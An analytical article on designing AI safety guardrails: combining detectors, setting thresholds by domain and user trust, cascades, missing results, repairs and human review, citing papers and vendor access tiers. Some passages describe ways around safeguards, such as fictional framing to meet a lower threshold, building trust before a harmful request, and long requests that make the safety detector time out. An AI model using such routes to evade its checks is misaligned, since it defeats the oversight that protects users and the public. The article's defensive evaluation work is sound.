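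The published settings also can't produce the improvement in medicine unless something other than the domain adjustment changed. All four medical thresholds are above 0.6, and raising a veto's thresholds can only add abstentions on the same scores, so the adaptive version should abstain on every safe medical prompt that the static version abstained on. Higher thresholds can explain the better recall but not the fall in false abstentions.

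The thresholds for creative writing are only slightly easier to explain. The safety threshold is 0.70, stricter than the static 0.6. The confidence and context thresholds match the static ones, and only the knowledge-boundary threshold is lower. A filter that misclassifies fictional violence as a threat, the problem Sharma and colleagues describe, would do so at least as often at 0.70 as at 0.6.

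Several details missing from the paper could resolve the conflict:

- **Trust.** A large enough deduction for trusted users would lower the medical thresholds below 0.6. For the safety detector it would have to exceed 0.35. Sharma and colleagues simulated each user's trust but give neither the trust scores nor $\beta$, and no result isolates the effect of trust.
- **Repetition.** If the static version also set the repetition threshold to 0.6, it would have abstained whenever a draft resembled an earlier reply even moderately. Medical replies often resemble one another. The gain would then come from relaxing the repetition check, which has nothing to do with domains.
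- **Direction.** If the software treats the scores as risk scores and abstains above the threshold, higher thresholds would reduce false abstentions. They would also reduce recall or leave it unchanged, but recall rose from 0.80 to 0.98.

A count of which detector caused each false abstention would help to separate these explanations. Sharma and colleagues don't publish one.

The strict mode's recall of 1.00 and precision of 0.50 are no better evidence. They mean the system abstained on every unsafe prompt and on an equal number of safe ones. If 300 of the 600 prompts were unsafe, it abstained on all 600, as would a program that refused everything. If 150 were unsafe, it abstained on 300 and correctly passed the other 300. Sharma and colleagues don't report the share of unsafe prompts.

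They add that relaxed thresholds can raise precision above 0.95 while keeping recall above 0.98. Their tables contain no such result for the 600 toxicity prompts, and the only similar figures come from the domain-labelled set.

The repetition detector reportedly stopped every runaway loop in long conversations, while standard guardrails didn't trigger until the conversation had nearly filled the model's context window. This is plausible because near-identical replies have a similarity close to 1, but the number of loops tested isn't reported.

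### How a cascade can undo the veto

Running every detector on every request takes time, so Sharma and colleagues arrange the checks in a cascade of four levels. Each level can pass the request, abstain, or forward it to the next level.

| Level | Checks | Stated time | Share of requests in the latency formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | keywords and text patterns | under 1 ms | 70% |
| 2 | fast classifiers | about 5 ms | 20% |
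| 3 | all five detectors | 20–50 ms | 8% |
| 4 | optional costly verification | 50 ms in the formula | 2% |

Multiplying each level's share by its time gives an expected delay of

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 5 + 0.08 \times 20 + 0.02 \times 50 = 4.3 \text{ ms}.$$

The measured average was 42.78 ms, ten times the estimate. The formula omits the time a request spends at earlier levels, but including it raises the estimate only to 5.5 ms. A larger discrepancy is that level 3 is supposed to take 20 to 50 ms, but the system took 118.26 ms without the cascade, when every request went through the full set of detectors. Even with 118 ms for level 3, the estimate is only about 15 ms. It would reach 43 ms if about a third of requests got to level 3, instead of a tenth.

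The system was still 2.8 times as fast with the cascade as without it. Sharma and colleagues emphasise a larger speedup of 10.5 times, but that is relative to a simulated version of an outside product that took 450 ms.

Their account of level 1 is also ambiguous. They say in one place that it catches about 70% of "obvious violations", and in another that it filters about 70% of all requests. If the second figure is right, most of the requests that leave at level 1 must be passes, because otherwise the system would refuse most of its traffic.

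A request that passes at level 1 gets only keyword and pattern checks. The ibuprofen question contains no alarming words, so it could pass there without the knowledge-boundary detector running. The system would then answer the question even though its any-detector rule requires it to abstain.

A cascade that can only abstain early doesn't have this problem. Each level either withholds the request or forwards it, and only the last level can release it. A request is therefore released only if every detector clears it, which is the same condition as the veto's. The order of the detectors affects the time taken but not the decision.

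Passing requests early can make the health assistant miss many faults. Suppose it runs the safety detector first and abstains if that detector flags the request. One version then runs the other three detectors in turn, stopping at the first flag. Another picks 70% of the requests that the safety detector clears, without regard to the other faults, and answers them with no further checks. It runs the other three detectors only on the remaining 30%.

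| Arrangement | False abstentions, of 900 | Misses, of 100 | Average detectors run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always run all four | 167 | 17 | 4.0 |
| Abstain early, never pass early | 167 | 17 | 3.6 |
| Abstain early and pass early | 82 | 59 | 1.8 |

Stopping at the first flag saves only a tenth of the work, because most requests are sound and a sound request has to clear every detector. Letting requests pass early saves much more work but more than triples the misses. If a miss is as bad as ten false abstentions, the weighted error total rises from 338 to about 667.

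Early passing can be harmless if the first level passes requests that the later detectors would clear anyway, such as a message that only says thank you. A designer can check this by sending a random sample of early passes through every detector. The share that any later detector flags measures how far the cascade departs from the veto.

### Which thresholds should depend on what

The domain mainly affects how bad each error is, so the rule that minimises expected loss can be used to adjust the thresholds. On a calibrated pass score, a threshold of $t$ is right if a miss is $t/(1-t)$ times as bad as a false abstention. Adding 0.15 to every threshold changes this ratio by a factor that depends on each detector's original threshold. The last column below instead assumes that every kind of miss is three times as bad in medicine as elsewhere.

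| Detector | Base threshold | Threshold plus 0.15 | How much worse this makes a miss | Threshold if a miss is three times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.80 | 0.95 | 4.8 times | 0.92 |
| Confidence | 0.70 | 0.85 | 2.4 times | 0.88 |
| Knowledge boundary | 0.60 | 0.75 | 2 times | 0.82 |
| Context | 0.70 | 0.85 | 2.4 times | 0.88 |

The formula automatically counts harmful answers as almost five times as bad in medicine but out-of-date answers as only twice as bad, because adding 0.15 matters more near 1 than near the middle of the scale. A designer might believe those ratios are right, but the formula sets them even if the designer doesn't.

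False abstentions can also be more harmful in medicine. If wrong answers and false abstentions both become three times as harmful, the threshold should stay the same.

A system also has to identify the domain, and users can influence its guess. A request with a safety score of 0.75 fails the base threshold of 0.80 but passes the fiction threshold of 0.70 if the user presents it as a scene from a novel. Applying the strictest threshold among all the domains that a request plausibly fits would prevent this, but the system would wrongly abstain more often for novelists.

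Adjusting thresholds by user is most justified for safety, because the same request can be harmful from one person and legitimate from another. Suppose 10% of the people who ask for working attack code are malicious, but only 0.1% of vetted security testers who ask are. A guard flags 80% of malicious requests and 5% of legitimate ones. After a flag, the chance that the request is malicious is 64% for a member of the public and 1.6% for a vetted tester. If a miss is as bad as four false abstentions, the system should abstain when that chance is above 20%, so it should refuse the member of the public but help the tester.

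The system may still need to abstain for a trusted user when a miss would do enough harm. If the code could shut down a power grid and a miss is as bad as 1,000 false abstentions, the system should abstain whenever the chance of malice exceeds 0.1%. It should then refuse the flagged request even from the vetted tester.

Trusting a user more doesn't change what the model knows. In the formula of Sharma and colleagues, a trust deduction of 0.15 cancels the whole medical adjustment for all four detectors. A medical draft with a confidence score of 0.74 would then fail the 0.85 threshold for a new user but pass the 0.70 threshold for a trusted one. The draft is equally likely to be wrong in both cases, and a wrong dose is just as dangerous for the trusted user.

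Expertise is different from trust. A pharmacist who will check the answer against a reference book may catch a mistake before it does harm, which justifies a lower confidence threshold. A system that records only whether a user has behaved well can't make this distinction.

| Detector | How the domain matters | How the user matters |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | how much harm misuse could do | whether the user has a legitimate purpose |
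| Confidence | how much harm a wrong answer could do | whether the user can check the answer |
| Knowledge boundary | how fast the facts change and how much errors matter | whether the user can check the answer |
| Context | what tone and caution the setting requires | what the user understands and prefers |

Sharma and colleagues define trust as the user's reliability over time, so an attacker could ask harmless questions for a month and then use the lower threshold for a harmful one.

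### Access tiers for vetted users

AI developers now relax some safeguards for users whose identity and work they have verified. Their public documents list which safeguards change and for whom, but they don't give thresholds, so readers can't tell whether a higher access tier lowers a threshold, switches off a classifier or replaces it with another.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products built on the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in those fields must apply for Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, differences between their benchmark scores reflect tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. On one set of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. Vetting a user changes what the model may answer without changing its knowledge,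 which fits the case for letting trust in a user adjust only the safety detector's threshold.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers of access for security work:

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | analysing malware, confirming that a vulnerability is real | individuals and organisations | no default limit |
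| Red Team | authorised attacks on a client's or employer's systems, writing attack code | organisations | 75 |
| Specialized | authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | organisations | 25 |

Applicants must provide more evidence for access that could do more harm. An individual applying for Defense access may need to show a passport and take a live photograph. A company applying for Red Team access must provide proof of its security work, such as testers' certifications, and attest to controls such as background checks. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized access with the US government.

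Some safeguards apply to every user. Anthropic prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent in all three tiers. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* separated activities that are almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware, from work with legitimate uses. Users could not unblock the malicious activities by applying to the program. Sharma and colleagues' formula sets no minimum threshold, so a high enough trust score could lower any threshold to zero.

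OpenAI's scheme also takes account of the model. OpenAI offers "reduced refusals" to approved security teams in two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

| Models | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | standard safeguards | reduced refusals | reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | standard safeguards | usually standard safeguards | reduced refusals |
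| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | standard safeguards | standard safeguards | reduced refusals |

The newest models require the higher tier, presumably because a miss could do more harm with a more capable model. Approval loosens restrictions only once an administrator grants access to particular users or projects and someone switches Daybreak on for the request. This limits the damage if a trusted person's account is used for a request unrelated to security work.

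Safeguards can also depend on what the user receives. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access to a model is the riskiest arrangement, because a malicious user can steer the model. A customer who receives only a finished patch for a flaw in their own software has much less opportunity to do so. The same person can therefore reasonably face different safeguards in two products.

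Developers ask for more oversight of users whose requests they refuse less often. Anthropic generally requires members of its program to let it retain data to look for misuse. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* describes extra monitoring for GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's model for security research, and checks on whether the model's behaviour matches what the user is authorised to do. Although these measures can't take back an answer, they can limit the number of misses from one account.

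Developers can also reduce false abstentions for everyone by improving the detector. In August 2026, Forkast reported that Anthropic had retrained its biology classifier to distinguish everyday health questions from risky research. Harmless biology questions then triggered the safeguard about 85% less often. When the safeguard does trigger, a less capable model answers the question.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the total number of blocks fell by about a further 55% between Fable 5.1 and 5.2. Anthropic describes the new safeguards as equally robust. The number of blocks can't confirm this, because a looser threshold would also reduce it. We would need to compare the miss rates of both versions on the same harmful requests.

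## What happens when detectors disagree

The four detectors can produce 16 patterns of flags, and they all agree in only two of them. With the health assistant's original error rates, the detectors disagree on about 250 of every 1,000 questions, and its rule has to settle each of those disagreements.

Disagreements have four main sources, and each needs a different remedy.

| Source | Example | Remedy |
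|---|---|---|
| The detectors answer different questions | a draft is harmless but out of date | none, since both results are right |
| One detector is noisy | the context detector flags plain, polite answers | improve or replace it |
| The scales differ | 0.7 is strict for one detector and lenient for another | reset a threshold |
| A detector returns nothing | a guard times out on a long request | repeat the check |

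Two detectors with the same job can use different criteria. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* found that safety policies differ between guard models and between test sets, so two guards can disagree about a text even when each applies its own policy correctly.

### Reading the 16 patterns

To find the source of a disagreement, a designer needs a log of every detector's result and a sample of drafts that people have labelled with their fault, if any. The table shows two such logs for 1,000 questions. In one, all the detectors have their original error rates. In the other, the context detector is noisy and flags 20% of the questions that don't have the fault it looks for, instead of 5%.

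| Flags raised | Patterns | Questions, normal log | Share faulty | Questions, noisy context detector | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 750 | 2% | 632 | 2% |
| Safety, confidence or knowledge boundary alone | 3 | 169 | 32% | 143 | 32% |
| Context alone | 1 | 56 | 32% | 174 | 11% |
| Context and one other | 3 | 12 | 47% | 38 | 36% |
| Two, not including context | 3 | 12 | 47% | 10 | 47% |
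| Three or four | 5 | 1 | 57% | 3 | 51% |

The noisy detector's lone flags are three times as common as before and much less often right. Grading 50 lone flags from each detector would usually identify the noisy one, because about 6 of its 50 would be on faulty drafts, compared with about 16 for each of the others.

A misplaced threshold can produce the same excess of flags as a noisy detector, but the logged scores distinguish the two cases. If the scores follow the bell curves used earlier, a good context detector with too strict a threshold flags 20% of sound drafts but catches 95% of its faults, and moving the threshold back restores the original 5% and 80%. The noisy detector catches only 80% of its faults while flagging 20% of sound drafts, and moving its threshold until it flags 5% of sound drafts would leave it catching about half of its faults.

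This check requires scores, which some products don't supply. *Poly-Guard* (2025) compared 19 guardrails by their yes-or-no labels because several commercial services, including Microsoft's and Amazon's, return no score.

Labelling each draft with its specific fault, instead of just good or bad, shows whether the detectors are detecting different faults. If the cases flagged only by the safety detector are harmful requests and those flagged only by the context detector are badly worded drafts, both detectors are working as intended. When two guards look for the same harm, the designer can label the disputed texts under each guard's written policy and check whether each guard is correct under its own policy.

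A missing result is easy to overlook if the log records it as a clearance. Recording "no result" as a third value raises the number of possible patterns from 16 to 81, but it shows whether a detector fails mostly on certain inputs, such as long requests or requests in a particular language.

Another useful test is to remove one detector at a time and count the decisions that change. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) did this with three language-model judges that decided by majority whether an answer passed. Each judge broke ties between the other two often enough to justify keeping all three. Under a veto, removing a detector changes exactly the decisions where it alone raised a flag. In the noisy log, that is 174 decisions for the context detector and about 48 for each of the others.

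### How each rule fails

Under a veto, the detector with the most needless flags largely determines the false-abstention rate, as in the earlier example of a poor safety detector. With the noisy context detector, there are 283 false abstentions, 154 of them on questions that only that detector flagged. Returning its rate of needless flags to 5% would remove 116 false abstentions, while a safety detector that never flagged a sound question would remove only 32.

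A majority vote has the opposite weakness, because several detectors that miss a fault can outvote the one that finds it. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge model-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs. People had labelled part of the feedback as valid or invalid. Most of the judges approved over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote rejected only 19.2% of it.

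Requiring just four votes for rejection raised this figure to 30.9% and still approved 95.5% of the valid feedback, but Jain and colleagues needed labelled examples to choose four. Letting any single judge veto would have caught over 70% of the invalid feedback, but it could have rejected up to 42% of the valid feedback, since all 14 judges approved only about 58% of it. Every judge missed the remaining invalid feedback, more than a quarter of the total, so no voting rule could have caught it. The judges are now old models, and all 14 were looking for the same fault, unlike the health assistant's detectors.

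Averaging a strong detector with a weak one can also give worse results than using the strong one alone. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) combined a simple rule-based check with each of two language-model judges on 2,700 answers. On a ranking scale where 0.5 is guessing, the check scored 0.640 and the judges scored 0.846 and 0.843. Averaging the check with each judge gave slightly lower scores than the judges alone, 0.841 and 0.837. The paper suggests learned weights, which would let the stronger detector dominate, or a separate threshold for each detector.

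The share of faulty answers in a test can affect which rule scores better. *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) combined two uncertainty signals to detect hallucinations. Flagging an answer when either signal crossed its threshold gave an F1 of 0.923, and requiring both gave 0.896. But the published figures imply that about 82% of the test answers were hallucinations, so flagging every answer would have given an F1 of about 0.90. The test therefore provides little evidence about which rule suits a system whose drafts are mostly sound, where extra false alarms matter more.

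### When a detector returns nothing

When a detector returns no result, the system can count that as a flag, count it as a clearance, or repeat the check. Suppose each of the health assistant's detectors fails to return a result on 2% of questions, for reasons unrelated to what the questions say.

| Treatment of a missing result | False abstentions, of 900 | Misses, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| (No results missing) | 167 | 17 |
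| Count as a flag | 224 | 16 |
| Count as a clearance | 164 | 19 |
| Repeat once, then count as a flag | 168 | 17 |

Repeating the check is clearly best if failures are brief and random, though it delays some answers. If the check can't be repeated, counting missing results as flags rather than clearances prevents about three misses but adds 60 false abstentions, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 22 times as bad as a false abstention.

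That calculation changes if users can make a detector fail. Suppose attackers learn that very long requests make the safety detector time out, so it returns nothing on 30% of harmful requests but only 2% of the rest. A request with a missing safety result then has a 28% chance of being harmful, almost as high as the chance of a fault after a lone flag. Repeating the check won't help if the request causes another timeout. Counting a missing safety result as a flag is therefore the sensible default, even when ordinary failures would justify being more lenient.

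Zabolotnii proposes a strict version of this. A mandatory check can pass, fail or be unknown, and the system treats unknown as a failure. It may repeat the check a limited number of times, then must hand the case to a person, postpone it or stop. If no qualified person is available before the deadline, the system must not approve the action automatically. Zabolotnii also warns that blocking by default can do harm, such as delaying care. For the health assistant, a fault in one server could block every answer at night, so the designer should decide in advance what users see when that happens.

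Missing results can also make two otherwise equivalent voting rules disagree. Suppose there are 14 judges, and one rule accepts an answer if at least 11 approve it, while the other rejects an answer if at least 4 reject it. When every judge votes, the two rules always give the same decision. But if 10 judges approve, 1 rejects and 3 return nothing, the first rule rejects the answer and the second accepts it.

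This difference mattered to Jain and colleagues, who initially had no usable verdict in 9.7% of cases, often because a judge had misquoted the feedback or returned the wrong format. Matching verdicts to the feedback more flexibly reduced that share to 3.5%. When the majority vote was used to estimate how much of a model's feedback was valid, its largest error then fell from 14.8 percentage points to 4.8. The four-rejection rule's results changed little, because a missing vote never counted as a rejection.

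A weighted sum needs a separate rule for missing results. If the safety detector returns nothing on the forged-prescription draft and the system averages the other three scores, the total is 0.95. Averaging assumes that the missing score equals the average of the rest. Counting it as 0 wouldn't stop this draft either, because the other three scores are high enough to put the total above the threshold.

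### Choosing a reason

When several detectors flag a draft, the system has to choose what to tell the user. Suppose someone asks the health assistant which websites still sell opioids without a prescription after last week's police raids. The request is dangerous, and the model has no information about last week. The safety score is 0.45, below its threshold of 0.8, and the knowledge-boundary score is 0.10, below its threshold of 0.6.

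| How the system chooses | What it tells the user | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, safety first | that it can't help find illegal sellers | treats a false safety flag as the real reason |
| Largest shortfall (0.50, knowledge boundary) | that its information may be out of date | implies that a newer source would be acceptable |
| All flags | both reasons | shows an attacker which checks to get around |

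Choosing the reason with the largest shortfall gives the worst answer here, because it compares distances on two scales that may have nothing in common and suggests that the date is the only obstacle. Weighting each risk by a penalty works better. With calibrated scores and the earlier penalties of 20 for a harmful answer and 5 for one beyond the model's knowledge, the weighted risks are 0.55 × 20 = 11 and 0.90 × 5 = 4.5, so safety becomes the reason. A fixed order gives the same result in this case and is easier to test.

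A safety-first order can still lead the assistant to misjudge the user. With the assistant's original error rates, about four questions in 1,000 raise the safety and knowledge-boundary flags and no others. Only 23% of these are harmful, another 23% are beyond the model's knowledge, and almost all the rest are sound. For example, a question about whether a painkiller recalled last week can kill might raise both flags. A reply chosen by safety-first order should therefore decline without accusing the user and point to a legitimate source of help.

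The log should keep every flag, even if the user sees only one reason. Besanson records each gate's result but also names one "winner gate", the one with the most restrictive response. In a simulation of stock orders with tight budgets, the evidence gate flagged 572 orders and the resource gate flagged 6,531, but the system held only 6,747, so both gates must have flagged 356 of them. The evidence gate was the winner for only 445 of the 572 orders it flagged, so anyone who judged it by its wins would undercount its flags by more than a fifth.

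### When a repair changes the draft

Some systems repair a flagged draft instead of withholding it. If the context detector flags a joke in a reply about a lump, the assistant can rewrite the reply in a suitable tone. But the other detectors scored the old draft, and the rewrite may have dropped a warning or changed a dose.

Besanson studied this problem with gates that check an AI agent's orders for stock. An evidence gate replaces suspect data with a trusted value, an authority gate limits the value of an order, and a resource gate limits its cost and carbon emissions. Correcting a unit cost changes the total value and the predicted spending, so the other two gates' earlier results no longer apply. The procedure for handling repairs is:

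1. Run the evidence gate. If it corrects a value, recalculate everything that depends on that value.
2. If the order would then exceed the budget and the system can reduce quantities, reduce the quantity and recalculate again.
3. Run every gate on the repaired order, including the evidence gate.
4. Apply the most restrictive result.

In one case, correcting the unit cost raised an order's value from 31.06 to 40.02, above a limit of 35.54. A system that checked only the original order let it through, but the full procedure sent it to a person. Over 30 simulated runs of about 10,000 orders each, checking only once materially changed the outcome for an average of 207.5 orders per run. The full procedure let through no order that broke a rule. Besanson placed the limit between the old and new values to provoke the problem, so these figures don't show how often it happens in practice.

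The order of two repairs can also change the result. Besanson applied the cost correction and the quantity reduction in both orders to 243 combinations of quantity, wrong cost, correct cost, cost budget and carbon budget. The results differed in 86 combinations (35%).

For example, suppose an agent orders 10 units with a recorded cost of 5 each, but the correct cost is 10 each and the budget is 60. If the system corrects the cost first, it finds that the order is too expensive and reduces it to 5 units, for a total of 50. If it checks the budget first, it calculates a total of 50 and leaves the quantity alone, and the correction then raises the total to 100. Running every gate again at the end would stop that order, but the buyer would get nothing instead of 5 units. Besanson therefore treats the order of repairs as part of the policy, which designers should write down and be able to audit.

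The 35% comes from a grid of chosen values, not from real orders. The two orders gave different results for 150 (75%) of 200 further combinations drawn at random within the same limits.

The health assistant could have the same problem if one repair adds a caution about kidney disease and another shortens the reply. Whichever repair runs last might undo the other, either by cutting the caution or by making the reply too long.

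Besanson's guarantee assumes that the gates always give the same result for the same input and that repeating the evidence repair changes nothing. A language model that scores or rewrites drafts may not meet either condition. The assistant therefore needs a limit on rewrites, both to save time and to reduce the chance that a fault gets through. If a fault survives every rewrite and the detector that should catch it has an independent 20% chance of missing it each time, checking the original and two rewrites gives the fault a 49% chance of passing that detector at least once. The true figure is probably lower because the detector would often give similar drafts the same result, but each extra attempt can only increase the chance.

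A repair can also introduce a fault. The evidence gate takes its replacement values from records it accepted earlier, and some of those contained errors it couldn't detect. In a daily ordering simulation, this led to an average of 14.7 bad replacements per run. Trusting a value only after three consistent records reduced the average to 0.2. An assistant that repairs drafts with text from earlier accepted answers would run a similar risk.

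Human approvals go out of date in the same way. Zabolotnii ties each approval to the exact content and rules that the person reviewed, so a change to either cancels it. On 18 scripted test cases, a version that followed all the requirements made the intended decision every time, while one that kept old approvals and checks after a change got 13 right. Zabolotnii wrote both the cases and the intended decisions, so this tests whether the program follows its design, not whether the design is safe.

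### Mixed rules and human review

A mixed rule gives only some detectors a veto. In Zabolotnii's version, mandatory checks can block an action, while scores such as confidence can only influence what happens next, for example whether the system tries again or asks a person. A low score can make the system more cautious, but no score is high enough to cancel a failed check.

The health assistant could let the safety, confidence and knowledge-boundary detectors veto a draft, and use context flags only to request a rewrite. About 56 drafts per 1,000 would then be rewritten instead of being withheld for a context flag alone. About 39 of these are sound, so the user would get a reworded answer instead of none. The main risk is that rewriting could make a sound draft worse, so all four detectors should check the result.

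Another option is to send uncertain cases to a person. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, gives a cost formula for content moderation that also works here. Let $p$ be the chance that a draft is faulty, $M$ the cost of a miss, $A$ the cost of a false abstention and $R$ the cost of a review. If the reviewer always decides correctly, review is the cheapest choice when

$$\frac{R}{M} < p < 1 - \frac{R}{A}.$$

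With $M = 4$, $A = 1$ and $R = 0.5$, the assistant should answer when the probability of being wrong is below 12.5%, abstain when it is above 50%, and ask for a review in between. Lowering $R$ to 0.2 widens the review band to between 5% and 80%. The band disappears when $R$ reaches $AM/(A+M)$, which is 0.8 in this example, leaving only the 20% threshold from Chow's rule.

A lone flag means a 32% chance of a fault, so with $R = 0.5$ it falls inside the band. Per 1,000 questions, reviewing every lone flag would reduce the assistant's false abstentions from 167 to 13 but would require 226 reviews. It wouldn't reduce the 17 misses, because they raise no flags. Users would also have to wait for the review, which matters to a parent asking about a fever at night.

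Reviewers don't always agree either. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million moderation records from 24 Reddit communities and found that moderators disputed one case in seven. Almost half of the disputed cases involved an automated decision. It is therefore too optimistic to assume that every review carries the same penalty and is always correct when the question is one of judgement, such as tone.

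The number of reviews can rise sharply when the inputs change. In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) tested a hate-speech detector that allowed posts with a risk score below 0.031, flagged those above 0.80 and sent the rest to review. They chose these thresholds on English posts, then ran the detector on 3,017 posts in English and in a machine-generated mixture of Tamil and English.

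| Result | English | Tamil–English mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Posts sent to review | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| Harmless posts flagged | 6.9% | 10.4% |
| Hateful posts allowed | 4.0% | 1.1% |

With the band, fewer hateful posts got through, but reviewers would have had more than twice the work. The system also chose a different action for 26.5% of the posts when only the language changed. Sending all of those disagreements to review reduced automatic errors but added still more reviews. The band may have been wider than necessary even for English, because Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues tried no upper threshold below 0.80, where the false-flag rate on their tuning data was still below their limit of 10%.

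A designer also has to decide which cases to send to reviewers. Yadav tested an unnamed commercial model on 142,658 online comments that groups of people had rated for toxicity. The model's uncertainty about its main verdict was no better than guessing at identifying the comments that raters disagreed on most, with a ranking score of 0.46. Its uncertainty across six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was a threat or an insult, scored 0.75. But uncertainty about the main verdict better predicted which automatic decisions would be serious mistakes.

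The narrower questions had a much smaller advantage on a set of 435 comments used to compare several models (0.607 against 0.562), and they didn't help models built specifically for moderation. For the health assistant, a band meant to prevent wrong doses should use how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. A band meant to find disputes about tone may need a different signal.

### An experiment with a gate and an instruction

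*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* tested a mixed rule that joins a weighted score to a second safeguard with a veto. The score is the plain average of three signals:

- how far three answers to the same question agree
- how similar the answer stays when the question is reworded
- how many of the answer's content words appear in the text supplied with the question

This gate abstains if the average is below 0.45 (in the paper, a deficit above 0.55). The other safeguard is an instruction to the model to abstain when the evidence is insufficient. In the combined system, either safeguard can stop the answer.

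The main experiment tested three OpenAI models, all now old, on 50 questions, ten of each of five kinds. Each model answered every question with no safeguard, with each of the two safeguards alone, and with both, for a total of 600 trials. The table shows the number of wrong decisions by GPT-4o-mini.

| Ten questions of each kind | No safeguard | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text contains the answer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
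| The text is empty or lacks the answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two sources contradict each other | 10 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| The text is on the topic but lacks the answer | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| No answer, and the user demands a confident one | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total, of 50 | 19 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

The gate did worst when the sources conflicted. The model picked one source and consistently repeated its answer, and the words of that answer appeared in the supplied text. The lowest values reported for these cases are 0.67 for agreement, 0.46 for rewording and 0.26 for the supplied text, and their average of 0.463 is just enough to pass. None of the three signals measures whether the sources agree, so the paper proposes adding a check for that.

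On the answerable questions, the instruction made the model withhold one of ten good answers. The gate alone would have passed that answer, but the combined system withheld it too. Judging by their separate results, the two safeguards disagreed on 11 of the 50 questions, and the instruction led to the right decision on ten of them.

Adding the gate to the instruction therefore did not improve accuracy for GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4o. With GPT-4o, the instruction alone and the combined system both made 98% of decisions correctly. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the combined system was right on 96% of questions and the instruction on 94%, a difference of one question. There were only ten questions of each kind, so the seven errors on conflicting sources are compatible with a true error rate from about 35% to 93%.

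The gate was more useful when a model followed the instruction poorly. The stress test mentioned earlier has 100 questions, all of which lack supporting text and call for abstention. GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on only 62 of them with the instruction but on all 100 with the gate. Missing text automatically lowers the gate's score because it sets the third signal to 0, so the other two must add up to at least 1.35 out of 2 for an answer to pass. The test can't measure how many good answers from the model's own knowledge the gate would withhold.

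In this test, GPT-4o-mini abstained on all 100 questions with the instruction alone but on only 98 with both safeguards, which looks impossible if either safeguard can block an answer. The model probably generated new answers for each condition, with some randomness, so the combined system did not evaluate the same drafts.

The paper suggests letting a very good gate score override the instruction, which might recover the withheld answer. For GPT-4o-mini, this would help only if that question had a better gate score than the ten questions the gate wrongly passed. The full system also needs about 22 model calls per question, so for a model that already follows the instruction well, checking for conflicting sources looks like a better use of the extra computation.
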